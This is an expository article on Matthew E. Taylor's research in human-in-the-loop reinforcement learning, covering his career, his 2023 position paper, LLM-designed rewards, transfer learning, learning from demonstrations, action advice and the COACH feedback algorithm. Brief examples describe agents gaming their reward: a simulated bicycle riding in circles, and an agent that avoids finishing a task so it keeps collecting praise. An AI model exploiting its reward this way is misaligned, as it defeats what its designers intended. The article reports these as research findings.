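# Matthew E. Taylor's research on human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning at Amii

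## Taylor, his lab and the argument that reinforcement learning depends on people

Matthew E. Taylor is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, where he directs the Intelligent Robot Learning (IRL) Lab. He is also a Fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a research institute with close ties to the university. His field is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. Much of Taylor's work concerns the people around the agent, whom textbook accounts tend to leave out. These people can demonstrate a task, advise on single actions, judge what the agent has just done, or check whether the reward matches what they wanted. Researchers use the term human-in-the-loop RL when people supply information or decisions before, during or after the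 agent's learning.

### From Texas to Edmonton

Taylor earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2008 under the RL researcher Peter Stone. According to the IRL Lab's *Matthew E. Taylor*, he then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Southern California and two and a half as an assistant professor at Lafayette College before moving to Washington State University. The IRL Lab started there in 2013.

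In 2017 he left for industry. Borealis AI, the artificial intelligence lab of the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), hired him as a senior researcher to "help lead and expand" its Edmonton institute, according to BetaKit's *RBC’s Borealis AI institute snags Washington State University professor*. Investment Executive gave the same title, and both it and RBC Borealis's own notice said he would lead research and expand the team. Amii's *Matthew (Matt) E. Taylor* lists him as formerly "the Principal Researcher at Borealis AI in Edmonton", so he also held that title at some point. Foteini Agrafioti headed Borealis AI as a whole. RBC (2017) had already announced the Edmonton lab that January, with the RL pioneer Richard Sutton as head academic adviser.

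Taylor stayed for two and a half years, doing applied and fundamental research that included experiments on demonstrations and action advice. In 2020 the lab moved to the University of Alberta, and he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post under Canada's national AI strategy, according to CIFAR's *Matthew Taylor*. In 2021 he and Kathryn Hume, then interim head of Borealis AI, wrote a *Harvard Business Review* article about RL for managers, which Amii's *AI’s Self-Teaching Abilities* (2021) describes. His University of Alberta staff directory entry, *Matthew Taylor*, lists getting machine learning out of academic labs and into companies among his research interests, which helps explain his later argument that reinforcement learning depends on people.

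### What somebody has to write down first

Suppose a robot has to reach its charger in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with the charger on square 4. The *state* is the square the robot occupies, and its *actions* are left and right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. In this example, a command works nine times in ten, and otherwise the wheels slip and the robot stays put. The *reward function* gives +10 for reaching the charger and −1 for every other step.

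A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "always go right". Running that policy from square 1 might leave the *trajectory* 1, right, 2, right, 3, right, 4, which is just the recorded sequence of states and actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 it comes to

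−1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9² × 10 = 6.2.

If the wheels slip once, the robot reaches the charger one step later and the return drops to 4.58. An RL algorithm tries actions, records the resulting rewards and adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

Such a task description is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025), a survey that Taylor co-wrote, uses the standard notation, in which an MDP is a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ) of states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor, and a policy π maps each state to a probability distribution over actions.

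People, not the robot, supplied all five items. They decided that the state would be the number of the robot's square rather than a camera image, and that the penalty for a wasted step would be a tenth of the reward for reaching the charger. They also decided that sending a robot down the corridor was worthwhile.

### The 2023 argument

In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that RL is fundamentally human in the loop. He also argues that agents can benefit greatly from people's knowledge, that ignoring this knowledge typically slows learning, and that a research community that overlooks these points will miss chances to make RL useful. It is a position paper with no experiments. Taylor divides the project life cycle into five phases and asks which of five groups can help in each: business staff, subject matter experts, the DevOps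 engineers who keep software running, laypeople, and machine learning specialists.

The first phase is finding a problem that suits RL. Technical staff have to judge whether an MDP can describe the problem well, whether RL could beat the existing process, and what data or simulators exist. The business side has to weigh the likely payoff against the chance of failure and the time needed. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor asks more specific questions, such as how serious failures are while the agent explores, and whether the team could first try an abstract version of the task to see how hard it is.

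The next step is to write the MDP. Academic researchers usually start from a fixed one, whereas a company has to build its own. Too many actions make learning slow, and too few rule out the best behaviour. Very low-level actions make the agent learn things a designer could have supplied, while very high-level ones prevent fine adjustment. Taylor's slides describe Aiden, a trading system from RBC. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the system has to buy or sell a set quantity of an asset within a time window at a good price relative to a benchmark. Its actions are to do nothing, trade a little or trade a lot. The reward depends on completing the trade and on the volume-weighted average price, Σ(price × volume) / Σ volume. The state variables were trade secrets, and the researchers knew only some of them. They could not have written this MDP by themselves, which directly illustrates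 Taylor's argument that reinforcement learning depends on people.

Taylor splits the third phase into two parts. The first covers the work people do even if nobody helps the agent learn. They choose the algorithm and network architecture, decide whether a simulator is worth building, and set the tuning budget. Automated search can take over some of this work, but the available data or simulation time limits it. The second part, which he numbers 3′, is human help with the learning itself, and he marks all five groups as useful for it. The kind of help to ask for depends on the person. A pilot can demonstrate flying, while a layperson can give positive or negative feedback or say which of two trajectories looks better.

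Someone then has to decide whether to deploy the agent. High reward is not enough to justify deployment, because an agent can earn it through behaviour nobody wanted. One of Taylor's examples is a simulated bicycle that rides in circles. The last phase is maintenance, when people must decide whether to retrain the agent from scratch if the plant changes, and who should rewrite the reward function if the business changes its goals. Taylor thinks this phase is the least understood, because so few companies have deployed RL.

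Four assumptions limit the argument. Taylor considers only real-world applications, where the agent's decisions have consequences outside a simulation. He assumes that people with different skills are willing and able to help, even if they make mistakes. He leaves out settings with several agents. He counts only help from humans, although he notes that agents can teach other agents too. The second assumption is generous, because expert time is often the scarcest thing in a project. The fourth seemed minor in 2023, but it now excludes help from language models, which is the most serious challenge to the paper.

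### Two claims that come apart

The claim that people must define the task needs different evidence from the claim that people's help speeds up learning. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, needed people to define the task but not to help it learn. People chose the games, coded the rules and set the reward at +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program then learned by playing itself, with no human games to copy. Taylor limits his paper to real-world tasks, which excludes board games. That limit is reasonable, because a game comes with a perfect simulator and an undisputed score, and most companies have neither.

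The second claim is empirical. Researchers can test it by training an agent with and without help and comparing the learning curves, and the result may vary with the task, the helper and the kind of help. Taylor cites earlier surveys to support the claim.

The first claim is harder to assess because Taylor words it in two ways. He writes that RL is "fundamentally" human in the loop, but also that "currently" a human must define the reward function, and he allows that future agents might go out into the world and learn tasks on their own. The claim is informative and worth testing as a report on engineering in 2023, because a better algorithm could make it false. As a statement about what RL *is*, it amounts to the observation that somebody has to want something before anybody builds an agent to get it, which no algorithm will refute. That is also true of other software, and Taylor himself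 says that most machine learning shares the property.

### Is reward enough?

Taylor argues against a well-known thesis from DeepMind researchers, including Richard Sutton, who advised RBC. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. In their main example, a squirrel trying to keep hunger down has to recognise nuts, plan where to cache them, remember the caches and bluff other squirrels about the locations, so one simple goal in a rich world requires many abilities. They add that the choice of reward may hardly matter. An agent that earned +1 for every round pebble might learn to navigate to beaches, build tools and persuade people to help.

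Taylor replies that the reward has to come from somewhere. This is true, but it does not contradict the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues are asking what would make an agent intelligent, and a reward for collecting pebbles may be enough for that. Taylor wants to know what would make an agent useful to whoever is paying for it. One example in his slides is a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta. Sensors provide the state, the actions include changing the chemicals and backwashing the filters, and the reward combines environmental and fiscal benefits. An agent that collects pebbles, however intelligently, would be no use there. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent such weighted combinations, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Scalar reward is not enough*. In either case, people have to choose the weights, for example by deciding how much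 money slightly cleaner water is worth.

The 2021 paper also gives people a larger role than Taylor's contrast suggests. It says that humans can determine the reward through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken remark, and that this helps with fuzzy goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. It counts those people as part of the agent's environment.

Researchers disagree about what to work on. Silver and colleagues list objectives specified by a human in the loop among the special cases whose solutions do not usually generalise, and they would rather work on the general problem. They offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience their agents would need. Learning through millions of failures is tolerable in a simulator but would be ruinous in a water plant, so Taylor's claim about the speed of learning matters most in the settings he cares about.

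### Language models in the human roles

In 2023 Taylor listed some automatic aids to writing an MDP, such as reward shaping (adding extra rewards to guide learning), and judged that they needed significant work before they could easily help to beat a subject matter expert's careful design. That judgement was soon out of date. The 2025 survey he co-wrote with Schoepp and colleagues covers three systems in which a large language model writes the reward function as program code. In Eureka, for example, the model proposes a batch of reward functions, a standard RL algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the best one. Schoepp and colleagues report that all three systems match or surpass rewards designed by human experts. They also caution that the results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, that the models can hallucinate or leave out critical details, and that the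 abstractions are simpler than the real world.

Eureka still needs a person to say what counts as good performance. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, set out to remove that step. They state the problem as finding

r* = argmax over r of F(L(r)),

where r is a candidate reward function, L(r) is the agent that results from training on it, and F is a fitness function that scores the agent. Eureka's users supply F. In the new system, LEARN-Opt, a language model writes F too: it drafts three independent evaluators from a text description of the system and a one-line objective such as "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", and the evaluators vote on the candidates.

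Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated control tasks. On average, both systems did worse than the simulator's default reward function on every task. The best of LEARN-Opt's ten runs beat the default on three tasks: balancing a pole, running as a four-legged "ant" and opening a cabinet door. That is impressive for a small, cheap model (GPT-4.1-nano), and stronger models may well need fewer attempts. But the researchers identified the best run with performance measures they had written themselves, so the human-written F that had been removed from the loop was still used to make the final selection.

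Language models can also replace the person giving feedback. In RL-VLM-F, another system in the survey, a model that handles both images and text compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to a written goal, producing the preference data that people would otherwise provide. For action advice, Schoepp and colleagues suggest "virtual oracles" that would remove the need for a human teacher, and they note that even occasionally correct advice can cut the time an agent spends exploring. The claim that help speeds up learning still stands, but the survey, which Taylor co-wrote, revises his argument by allowing that the helper need not be human.

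Je-Gal, Yi and Lee (2025), in *A-LAMP*, try to automate the whole formulation phase. Their pipeline of specialised language-model agents reads a plain description of a task, extracts the objective, variables and constraints, writes the MDP, simulator and training code, and trains a policy. The table gives success rates over 20 trials per task, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. The last column is for GPT-4o without the pipeline.

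| Task | Correct MDP | Code runs | Working policy | Working policy, GPT-4o alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 100% | 95% | 95% | 45% |
| Mountain-car | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| Wireless scheduling | 100% | 100% | 45% | 20% |
| Drone delivery | 80% | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| Inventory management | 100% | 55% | 30% | 5% |

(For the last three tasks these figures include an error-correction step in which the system may ask a human expert to clarify something.)

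The first column is surprising because writing the MDP, which Taylor treated as a job for experts in long conversation with each other, went right at least four times in five. Most of the failures came later, in the code and the training. There is some reason to doubt the label "correct", though. In a mountain-car run that Je-Gal and colleagues present as a success, the extracted goal is to "minimize the cumulative reward". The reward in that task is −1 per time step until the car reaches the hilltop, so an agent that minimised it would never get there. The run still produced a working policy, but a human reader would have wanted to fix that line.

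Later work leaves still more of the design to language models. In *SCALAR* (2026), a language model specifies whole skills, including the conditions that must hold before and after each one. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, on the grounds that earlier methods for writing rewards often needed either human feedback or extensive search.

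That leaves the first phase, choosing a problem. Taylor wrote in 2023 that "current agents" could perform none of the scientific, business or subject-specific analyses this involves. That no longer holds for all AI, because one of the technical questions on his list is whether an MDP can describe the problem, and A-LAMP can produce one. But A-LAMP starts after someone has chosen the problem. Four of its five task descriptions end with the sentence "I will solve this problem using reinforcement learning", and the mountain-car description even states the reward.

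Some systems do choose their own problems, in a narrower sense. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model invents reasoning tasks and learns from solving them, with no data curated by humans. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use RL to train a generator that writes practice material at the edge of what a second model can learn. The second model's predictions on natural data improve steadily with more computation. Both systems select problems for how much they will help the learner, whereas a company choosing a project wants to know how the project will benefit the company and whether RL is the right tool. A direct test of whether a current model can make that choice would be to give it a company's raw list of problems, including some that don't suit RL, and compare its picks with what happened when engineers tried the problems.

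## Transfer between tasks, demonstrations and action advice

As a doctoral student, Taylor was already testing whether agents learn faster with help. At first the help came from another agent instead of a person. One agent learned an easy task, and a second agent used what the first had learned to start a harder one, a method called transfer learning.

### Reusing values from an easier task

In *Transfer Learning via Inter-Task Mappings for Temporal Difference Learning*, Taylor, Stone and Liu (2007) used Keepaway, a simulated robot soccer game. Three "keepers" try to keep the ball from two "takers" inside a 25-metre square. The episode ends when a taker gets the ball or it leaves the square. The keeper with the ball can hold it, pass to the closer teammate or pass to the further one. The state consists of 13 distances and angles, and the reward is the number of time steps the ball stays in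 play.

The keepers learn an *action value* Q(s, a), the return they can expect after taking action a in state s. An algorithm called Sarsa corrects the estimate after each decision:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + Q(s′, a′)),

where r is the reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α is the learning rate. Suppose a keeper values a pass at 50 time steps. The ball stays in play for 10 steps, and the keeper values its next action at 60. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the pass rises from 50 to 52.

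Adding a keeper and a taker makes the game harder and gives it 19 state variables and four actions, so the old values no longer fit. An *inter-task mapping* pairs each state variable and action in the new task with the most similar one in the old task. "Hold" goes with "hold", but "pass to the third-closest teammate" has no exact counterpart, so it goes with "pass to the second-closest". Likewise, the distance to the third-closest teammate goes with the distance to the second-closest. The program then copies the learned values along these pairs, so the new keepers cannot tell the two passes apart at first and have to learn the difference.

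Taylor and his co-authors measured how many simulated hours four keepers needed before they could hold the ball for an average of 11.5 seconds. Each row averages at least 25 runs.

| Practice episodes with 3 keepers | Hours of practice | Hours in the harder game | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 30.84 | 30.84 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 24.99 | 25.02 |
| 250 | 0.67 | 16.98 | 17.65 |
| 3,000 | 9.67 | 9.12 | 18.79 |
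| 6,000 | 21.65 | 8.56 | 30.21 |

Long practice on the easy task makes sense if that task has already been learned for another reason, or if several later tasks can reuse what was learned. Otherwise 250 episodes is the best choice in the table, and 6,000 saves almost nothing overall. The gain in the second row is surprising, because keepers can't learn much soccer in two minutes. Part of it probably comes from starting any value that practice didn't update at the average of the copied values instead of at zero.

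The teacher and student were both programs here, but a person wrote the mapping. Taylor, Whiteson and Stone (2007) later presented a way to learn a mapping when nobody supplies one.

### Negative transfer, and a hundred robot bodies

Transfer can also make an agent learn more slowly, or end up performing worse, than if it had learned from scratch. This is called *negative transfer*. A mapping that paired "hold" with "pass" could easily cause it, because the keepers would start with wrong estimates and have to unlearn them.

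Recent work from Taylor's group avoids hand-written mappings. Przystupa, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments*, trained one neural network to control 100 simulated robot bodies and then adapted it to six new ones. For each limb, the network receives a separate block of numbers describing properties such as mass and joint limits, and it produces an action. It can therefore control bodies with different numbers of limbs without anyone matching their parts by hand. The robots had to learn, without a human teacher, to run as fast as possible over flat ground, over uneven ground and around obstacles.

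The researchers wanted to know how much of the network they had to retrain for a new body, because a robot may carry little computing power. Retraining less than 1% of the parameters often improved on the unadapted network, though retraining all of them usually worked best. On uneven ground, for instance, the first test body scored 1,260 with the unadapted network, 1,970 with only the output layers retrained and 2,254 with the whole network retrained. A network trained from scratch on that body scored 1,679.

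Transfer did not help the third body on the obstacle course. Training from scratch scored 1,843, and all six kinds of partial retraining scored significantly lower, between 1,456 and 1,673. This is negative transfer by the definition above, but partial retraining also freezes most of the network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of transfer from the effect of freezing. Full retraining, which freezes nothing, scored 1,706, not significantly lower than training from scratch. The unadapted network's low starting score on this body (333) was not a reliable warning, since it started even lower on uneven ground (137), where full retraining went on to beat training from scratch by a wide margin.

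### Learning from three minutes of a person's play

A human teacher has no table of action values for the agent to copy, and sees the task differently from the agent. In Keepaway, the person watches players move on a screen, while the agent receives 13 numbers. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Human Demonstrations of Varying Ability* (Taylor, Suay and Chernova, 2011) addresses this with a method called Human-Agent Transfer (HAT), which needs only a record of what the person did in each state.

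The teacher used a keyboard to tell the keeper with the ball when to pass and to whom. If the teacher pressed nothing, the keeper held the ball. Twenty episodes took less than three minutes.

A standard rule-learning program then condensed the record into if-then rules. It found four rules for the first teacher, which predicted the teacher's choices with over 87% accuracy in cross-validation. Three give conditions for passing, and the fourth is to hold the ball otherwise. One passing rule applies only when a certain angle is between 74.84 and 76.26 degrees. Soccer players don't base passes on such a narrow range, so the rule is probably an accident of the small sample, and the agent needs some way to overrule it.

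In the last step the agent learns by RL, with a bias towards the rules. Taylor and his co-authors tried three kinds of bias:

- *Value Bonus* adds 10 to the value of whichever action the rules suggest.
- *Extra Action* gives the agent one more option, "do what the rules say", whose value it learns like any other.
- *Probabilistic Policy Reuse* makes the agent follow the rules with probability ψ, act at random with probability ε, and otherwise choose the action it values most. Since ψ shrinks over time, the agent relies more and more on its own experience.

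(With the first two, the agent has to follow the rules for the first 100 episodes.)

A HAT agent can outperform its teacher because its reward still comes from the game. It keeps updating its action values, so it can drop a suggested action once it learns that another earns more, whereas an agent that only imitated would keep the teacher's bad habits.

The first teacher, who had researched Keepaway for years, kept the ball for an average of 10.4 seconds per episode. After 30 simulated hours, the HAT agents averaged between 15.1 and 16.0 seconds, depending on the kind of bias. Agents with no demonstration also beat the teacher, reaching 14.3 seconds, and only the HAT agents using Extra Action ended significantly above that.

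The demonstrations had a clearer effect on learning speed. Unaided agents took 13.5 simulated hours to reach 14 seconds, compared with 10.1 for Value Bonus, 8.57 for Extra Action and 7.9 for Probabilistic Policy Reuse. Three minutes of a person's time saved up to 5.6 simulated hours. Simulating those hours takes only about half an hour of computing, but a physical robot would have to play them in full.

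### Do bad teachers matter?

Two more people then gave demonstrations. Teacher B was new to Keepaway and practised for about 100 games, while teacher C was an expert on learning from demonstrations who practised for 10. The researchers also handicapped B, first by running the game about five times faster and then by forbidding passes to the further teammate. All the agents below used Probabilistic Policy Reuse, with 10 runs per row. The "start" column compares their first episodes with those of unaided agents. The last column is the sum of the hourly averages over the 30 hours, so faster learning raises it. All durations are in seconds.

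| Demonstration | Teacher's average | Agent's start | Agent's final average | Sum over training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 14.3 | 380 |
| Teacher A | 10.4 | −0.30 | 15.2 | 411 |
| Teacher B | 10.5 | +3.35 | 15.7 | 423 |
| Teacher C | 11.3 | +0.15 | 16.2 | 424 |
| B, fast game | 4.3 | −2.37 | 16.0 | 401 |
| B, fewer actions | 5.2 | −1.26 | 16.0 | 404 |
| Worst episodes of A and C | 4.6 | +0.37 | 16.1 | 419 |
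| Best episodes of A and C | 17.2 and 18.0 | +2.15 | 15.7 | 431 |

Bad demonstrations did surprisingly little harm. Agents that learned from B's fast games started more than two seconds behind the unaided agents, a brief case of negative transfer, but still did significantly better over training as a whole. In the last row, the agents did not beat their demonstrations, though choosing a teacher's ten longest episodes also selects the luckiest ones.

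Taylor and colleagues suggest that the quantity of demonstrations may matter more than their quality, because agents learned more slowly from 10 of A's episodes than from all 20. I would not rely on that comparison, because the 10 episodes, chosen at random, averaged only 7.5 seconds, so they were worse as well as fewer. The researchers also note that, with three teachers, the results may not apply to other people.

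### When to follow the demonstration

HAT's rules suggest an action in every state, including states unlike any the teacher visited. In 2017 Wang and Taylor, in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Confidence-Based Demonstrations*, added a confidence check and called the result CHAT. In its main version, the confidence that the teacher would choose action i in state x is

C_i(x) = exp(−d(x, μ_i) − b_i).

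Here μ_i is the average of the states in which the teacher chose action i, and d is the squared distance from that average, scaled by how spread out those states were. The term b_i adjusts for the spread and for how often the teacher chose the action. Confidence falls quickly as the agent moves away from states like those the teacher encountered.

When the agent consults the demonstration, it follows the suggestion only if the confidence reaches a threshold, which was 0.9 in the main Keepaway tests. Otherwise it takes a default action, which may be random. The chance of consulting the demonstration shrinks during training. In Keepaway, the program multiplies it by 0.999 at each step, so it falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

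A human player recorded three sets of 20 Keepaway episodes in different styles, and a trained agent supplied a fourth. CHAT's check helped most with the worst set, a "novice" style whose episodes averaged 7.45 seconds. With this set, HAT's head start over unaided agents was 1.44 seconds and CHAT's was 3.49. The trained agent's set also gave CHAT a bigger head start than the human's "complex" set, 4.55 seconds against 3.37, although episodes in both sets averaged 10.1 seconds. The human was deliberately inconsistent in the complex style, which probably explains some of the gap.

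The results were weaker in a version of *Super Mario*. About 15 minutes of human play helped CHAT agents beat both HAT agents and unaided agents. RL agents can eventually outperform their teachers, but there is no guarantee of when, and the CHAT agents never matched the person's performance within the training time.

The check measures how predictable the teacher is, so a teacher who makes the same mistake every time will earn high confidence. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reuse of Prior Knowledge* (2018), the agent instead decides during online learning whether to use the demonstrator's knowledge.

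### A search program as demonstrator

While Taylor was at Borealis AI, he and two colleagues used a program instead of a person as the demonstrator. In *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019) used a small two-player version of Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up. A bomb explodes ten time steps after a player places it. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (2018) explains that this makes an exploring agent very likely to kill itself. Many agents learn never to place bombs, which is safe but makes it hard to win.

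The demonstrator was Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out moves in a simulator, continues each one with random play, and prefers moves that turn out well. Each random continuation is a "rollout". The learning algorithm, A3C, runs many copies of the agent in parallel, all updating one shared network. Kartal and his co-authors let the search program choose the moves for one or more of these copies, and added a penalty that trains the network to imitate them:

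L = L_A3C − (1/N) Σ log p_i,

where L_A3C is the usual training loss, N is the number of moves in the episode and p_i is the probability the network gave to the search program's i-th move. A move the network thought 90% likely adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it thought 10% likely adds 2.30. The other copies learn purely from reward.

Against the game's standard rule-based opponent, search alone averaged −0.23 and A3C alone −0.27, while the combination learned faster and did better than either. A demonstrator with 150 rollouts per move played better than one with 75, but agents learned faster from the weaker one. Kartal and colleagues think this is because the weaker demonstrator is quicker and so provides more examples in the same time. They ran each setting only three times.

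### Advice on a budget

A person can't demonstrate for three days without a break, as a search program can, so it is useful to know when a little help does the most good. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied *action advice*, where a teacher watches a student learn and sometimes tells it which action to take. They used only programs as teachers and students, but hoped that such teachers might one day train human players, whose patience is limited.

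The simplest strategy, *early advising*, spends the whole budget on the first states the student meets. *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice matters, measured by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

with the maximum and minimum taken over the available actions, using the teacher's own action values. Suppose a Pac-Man teacher values the two directions in an empty corridor at 900 and 880. The importance is 20, and the teacher stays silent. At a junction with a ghost on one side the values might be 900 and 300, and an importance of 600 is worth a piece of advice.

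Advice is still wasted if the student was already about to do the right thing. In *mistake correcting*, the student announces its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only when the state is important and the action is wrong. In *predictive advising*, the teacher instead guesses the intended action from the student's recent behaviour.

In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one good game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. Mistake correcting generally worked best. Predictive advising matched it for some students, but did slightly worse than importance advising when the teacher and student used different descriptions of the game and the teacher predicted only 61% of the student's moves correctly. Early advising had no significant effect on students that used the better of two descriptions of the game. Some students learned from teachers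 with less potential than their own and then outperformed them.

The comparison favors the more sophisticated strategies because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pair of teacher and student and reported the best. Early advising has no threshold to tune.

In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found that both a teacher's average score and its coefficient of variation are important when choosing who should give advice. The coefficient of variation measures how much the scores vary relative to their average.

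### Letting the student ask

Importance advising would be awkward for a human teacher because it needs numerical action values, which people don't have. It also reduces only the amount of advice the teacher gives, since the teacher must still watch every step. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues had the student decide when to ask for advice in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), another Borealis project.

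The student's network produces several separate estimates of each action's value, five in the main experiments. The estimates start out different and tend to converge as the student gains experience, so disagreement suggests it has more to learn about a state. The student computes the variance of the estimates for each action, averages the variances over the actions, and asks for advice if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the five estimates for one action are 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. Their variance is 0.17. If the other actions have similar variances, the average is above the first experiment's threshold of 0.11 and the student asks for advice. Later the estimates might be 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.004, and the student acts without asking.

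The first test used a small grid with holes to avoid and an optimal program as teacher. According to the results section, asking when unsure tied with importance advising while using less advice, although the abstract describes it as better in both tests. In the video game Pong, with a trained agent as teacher, asking when unsure clearly beat importance advising and again used less advice. The size of that advantage is uncertain because the Pong curves average 20 runs and their shaded bands are only 60% confidence intervals.

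The approach depends on estimating the student's uncertainty accurately, but its estimates can agree and all be wrong. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the student's own imperfections interfere with deciding when to ask for advice, and use a separate model to make that decision. Nuttall (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, compared three ways of estimating uncertainty, noting that researchers had mostly relied on disagreement between models without examining the alternatives. Sahir and Das (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, have the student also build a model of its teacher, which it can sometimes consult instead of asking again.

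Da Silva and his co-authors motivate their method with a robot that has a couple of minutes of a person's time, but they tested it only with programs as teachers. A program can answer instantly from any position, while a person brought in mid-game may need a moment to work out what is going on. In the 2011 Keepaway experiments, just speeding up the game cut teacher B's average from 10.5 seconds to 4.3.

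## Learning from people's judgements of behaviour

Action advice is useful only if the teacher knows the right action while there is still time to take it. Judging what an agent has just done is easier, because even someone who can't fly a drone can see that it has crashed. Researchers call such judgements *evaluative feedback*. A person can give it by praising or criticising single actions, choosing between two recorded clips, or rating one clip. In each case the algorithm relies on an assumption about what the judgement means, and a wrong assumption can make the agent learn the wrong behaviour.

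### The same step, praised and punished

The simplest theory is that feedback is reward. A person presses a button for good or bad, and an ordinary RL algorithm maximises the total. Because a reward function is fixed, this assumes that people respond to the same action in the same state in the same way each time. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which Taylor co-authored, tested that assumption.

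The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant rated the dog by moving a slider between −50 and +50, with labels such as scolding and treats. But the researchers had scripted all three of the dog's walks. The first two differed between groups, while on the third the dog always took a safe but slow detour. The table shows the feedback on the first step of the third walk.

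| First two walks | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| The same safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish the identical step when it wasn't, a pattern that no fixed reward function can reproduce. The group that saw an improvement differed significantly from the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

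Treating feedback as reward can fail even when the feedback is perfectly consistent. If a trainer gives +1 for every correct step, an agent that maximises total reward can collect more by never finishing the task, because the rewards stop when it finishes. For this reason, Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, did badly with this kind of feedback in a simulated grid world.

### COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback is closer to an *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

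A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the action value, and V(s) is the average of the action values in state s, weighted by how often the current policy chooses each action. MacGlashan and colleagues use three actions to show how an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), can change sign. If the actions are worth 2, 5 and 9 and the agent almost always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action's advantage is about +3. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, V is about 9 and the middle action's advantage is about −4. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage would first praise the middle action and later punish it.

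This matches the feedback participants gave to the dogs that had improved or got worse, but not to the dog that took the detour every time. A step that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, but participants gave that dog −18.3 on average. They were probably also comparing its route with the one they wanted.

The algorithm built on this idea is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). After each piece of feedback f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

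Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here α is the learning rate, π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from having more influence just because they are chosen more often. If f equals the advantage, the updates on average follow the slope of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. A real trainer can't see the policy and has to estimate it by watching the agent.

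The robot test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller. Because people take a moment to react, the program applied each press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier. COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes.

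TAMER, an earlier algorithm, learned only three of the five behaviours. It treats feedback as a measurement of how good an action is, so praise can make the action less likely. The trainer rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, and TAMER learned a high value for staying. A single later +1 was below that value, so it lowered the estimate, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action. The comparison is only qualitative, and the trainer was a co-author who knew which feedback COACH was designed for.

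### What COACH leaves out

Four years later, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can settle on a sub-optimal policy because it ignores the discount factor γ. (Michael Littman co-wrote both papers.) In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five states. Going left earns 4 and then 10, which is worth 4 + 10γ, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, left is worth only 9, but COACH still goes left because it behaves as if γ were 1.

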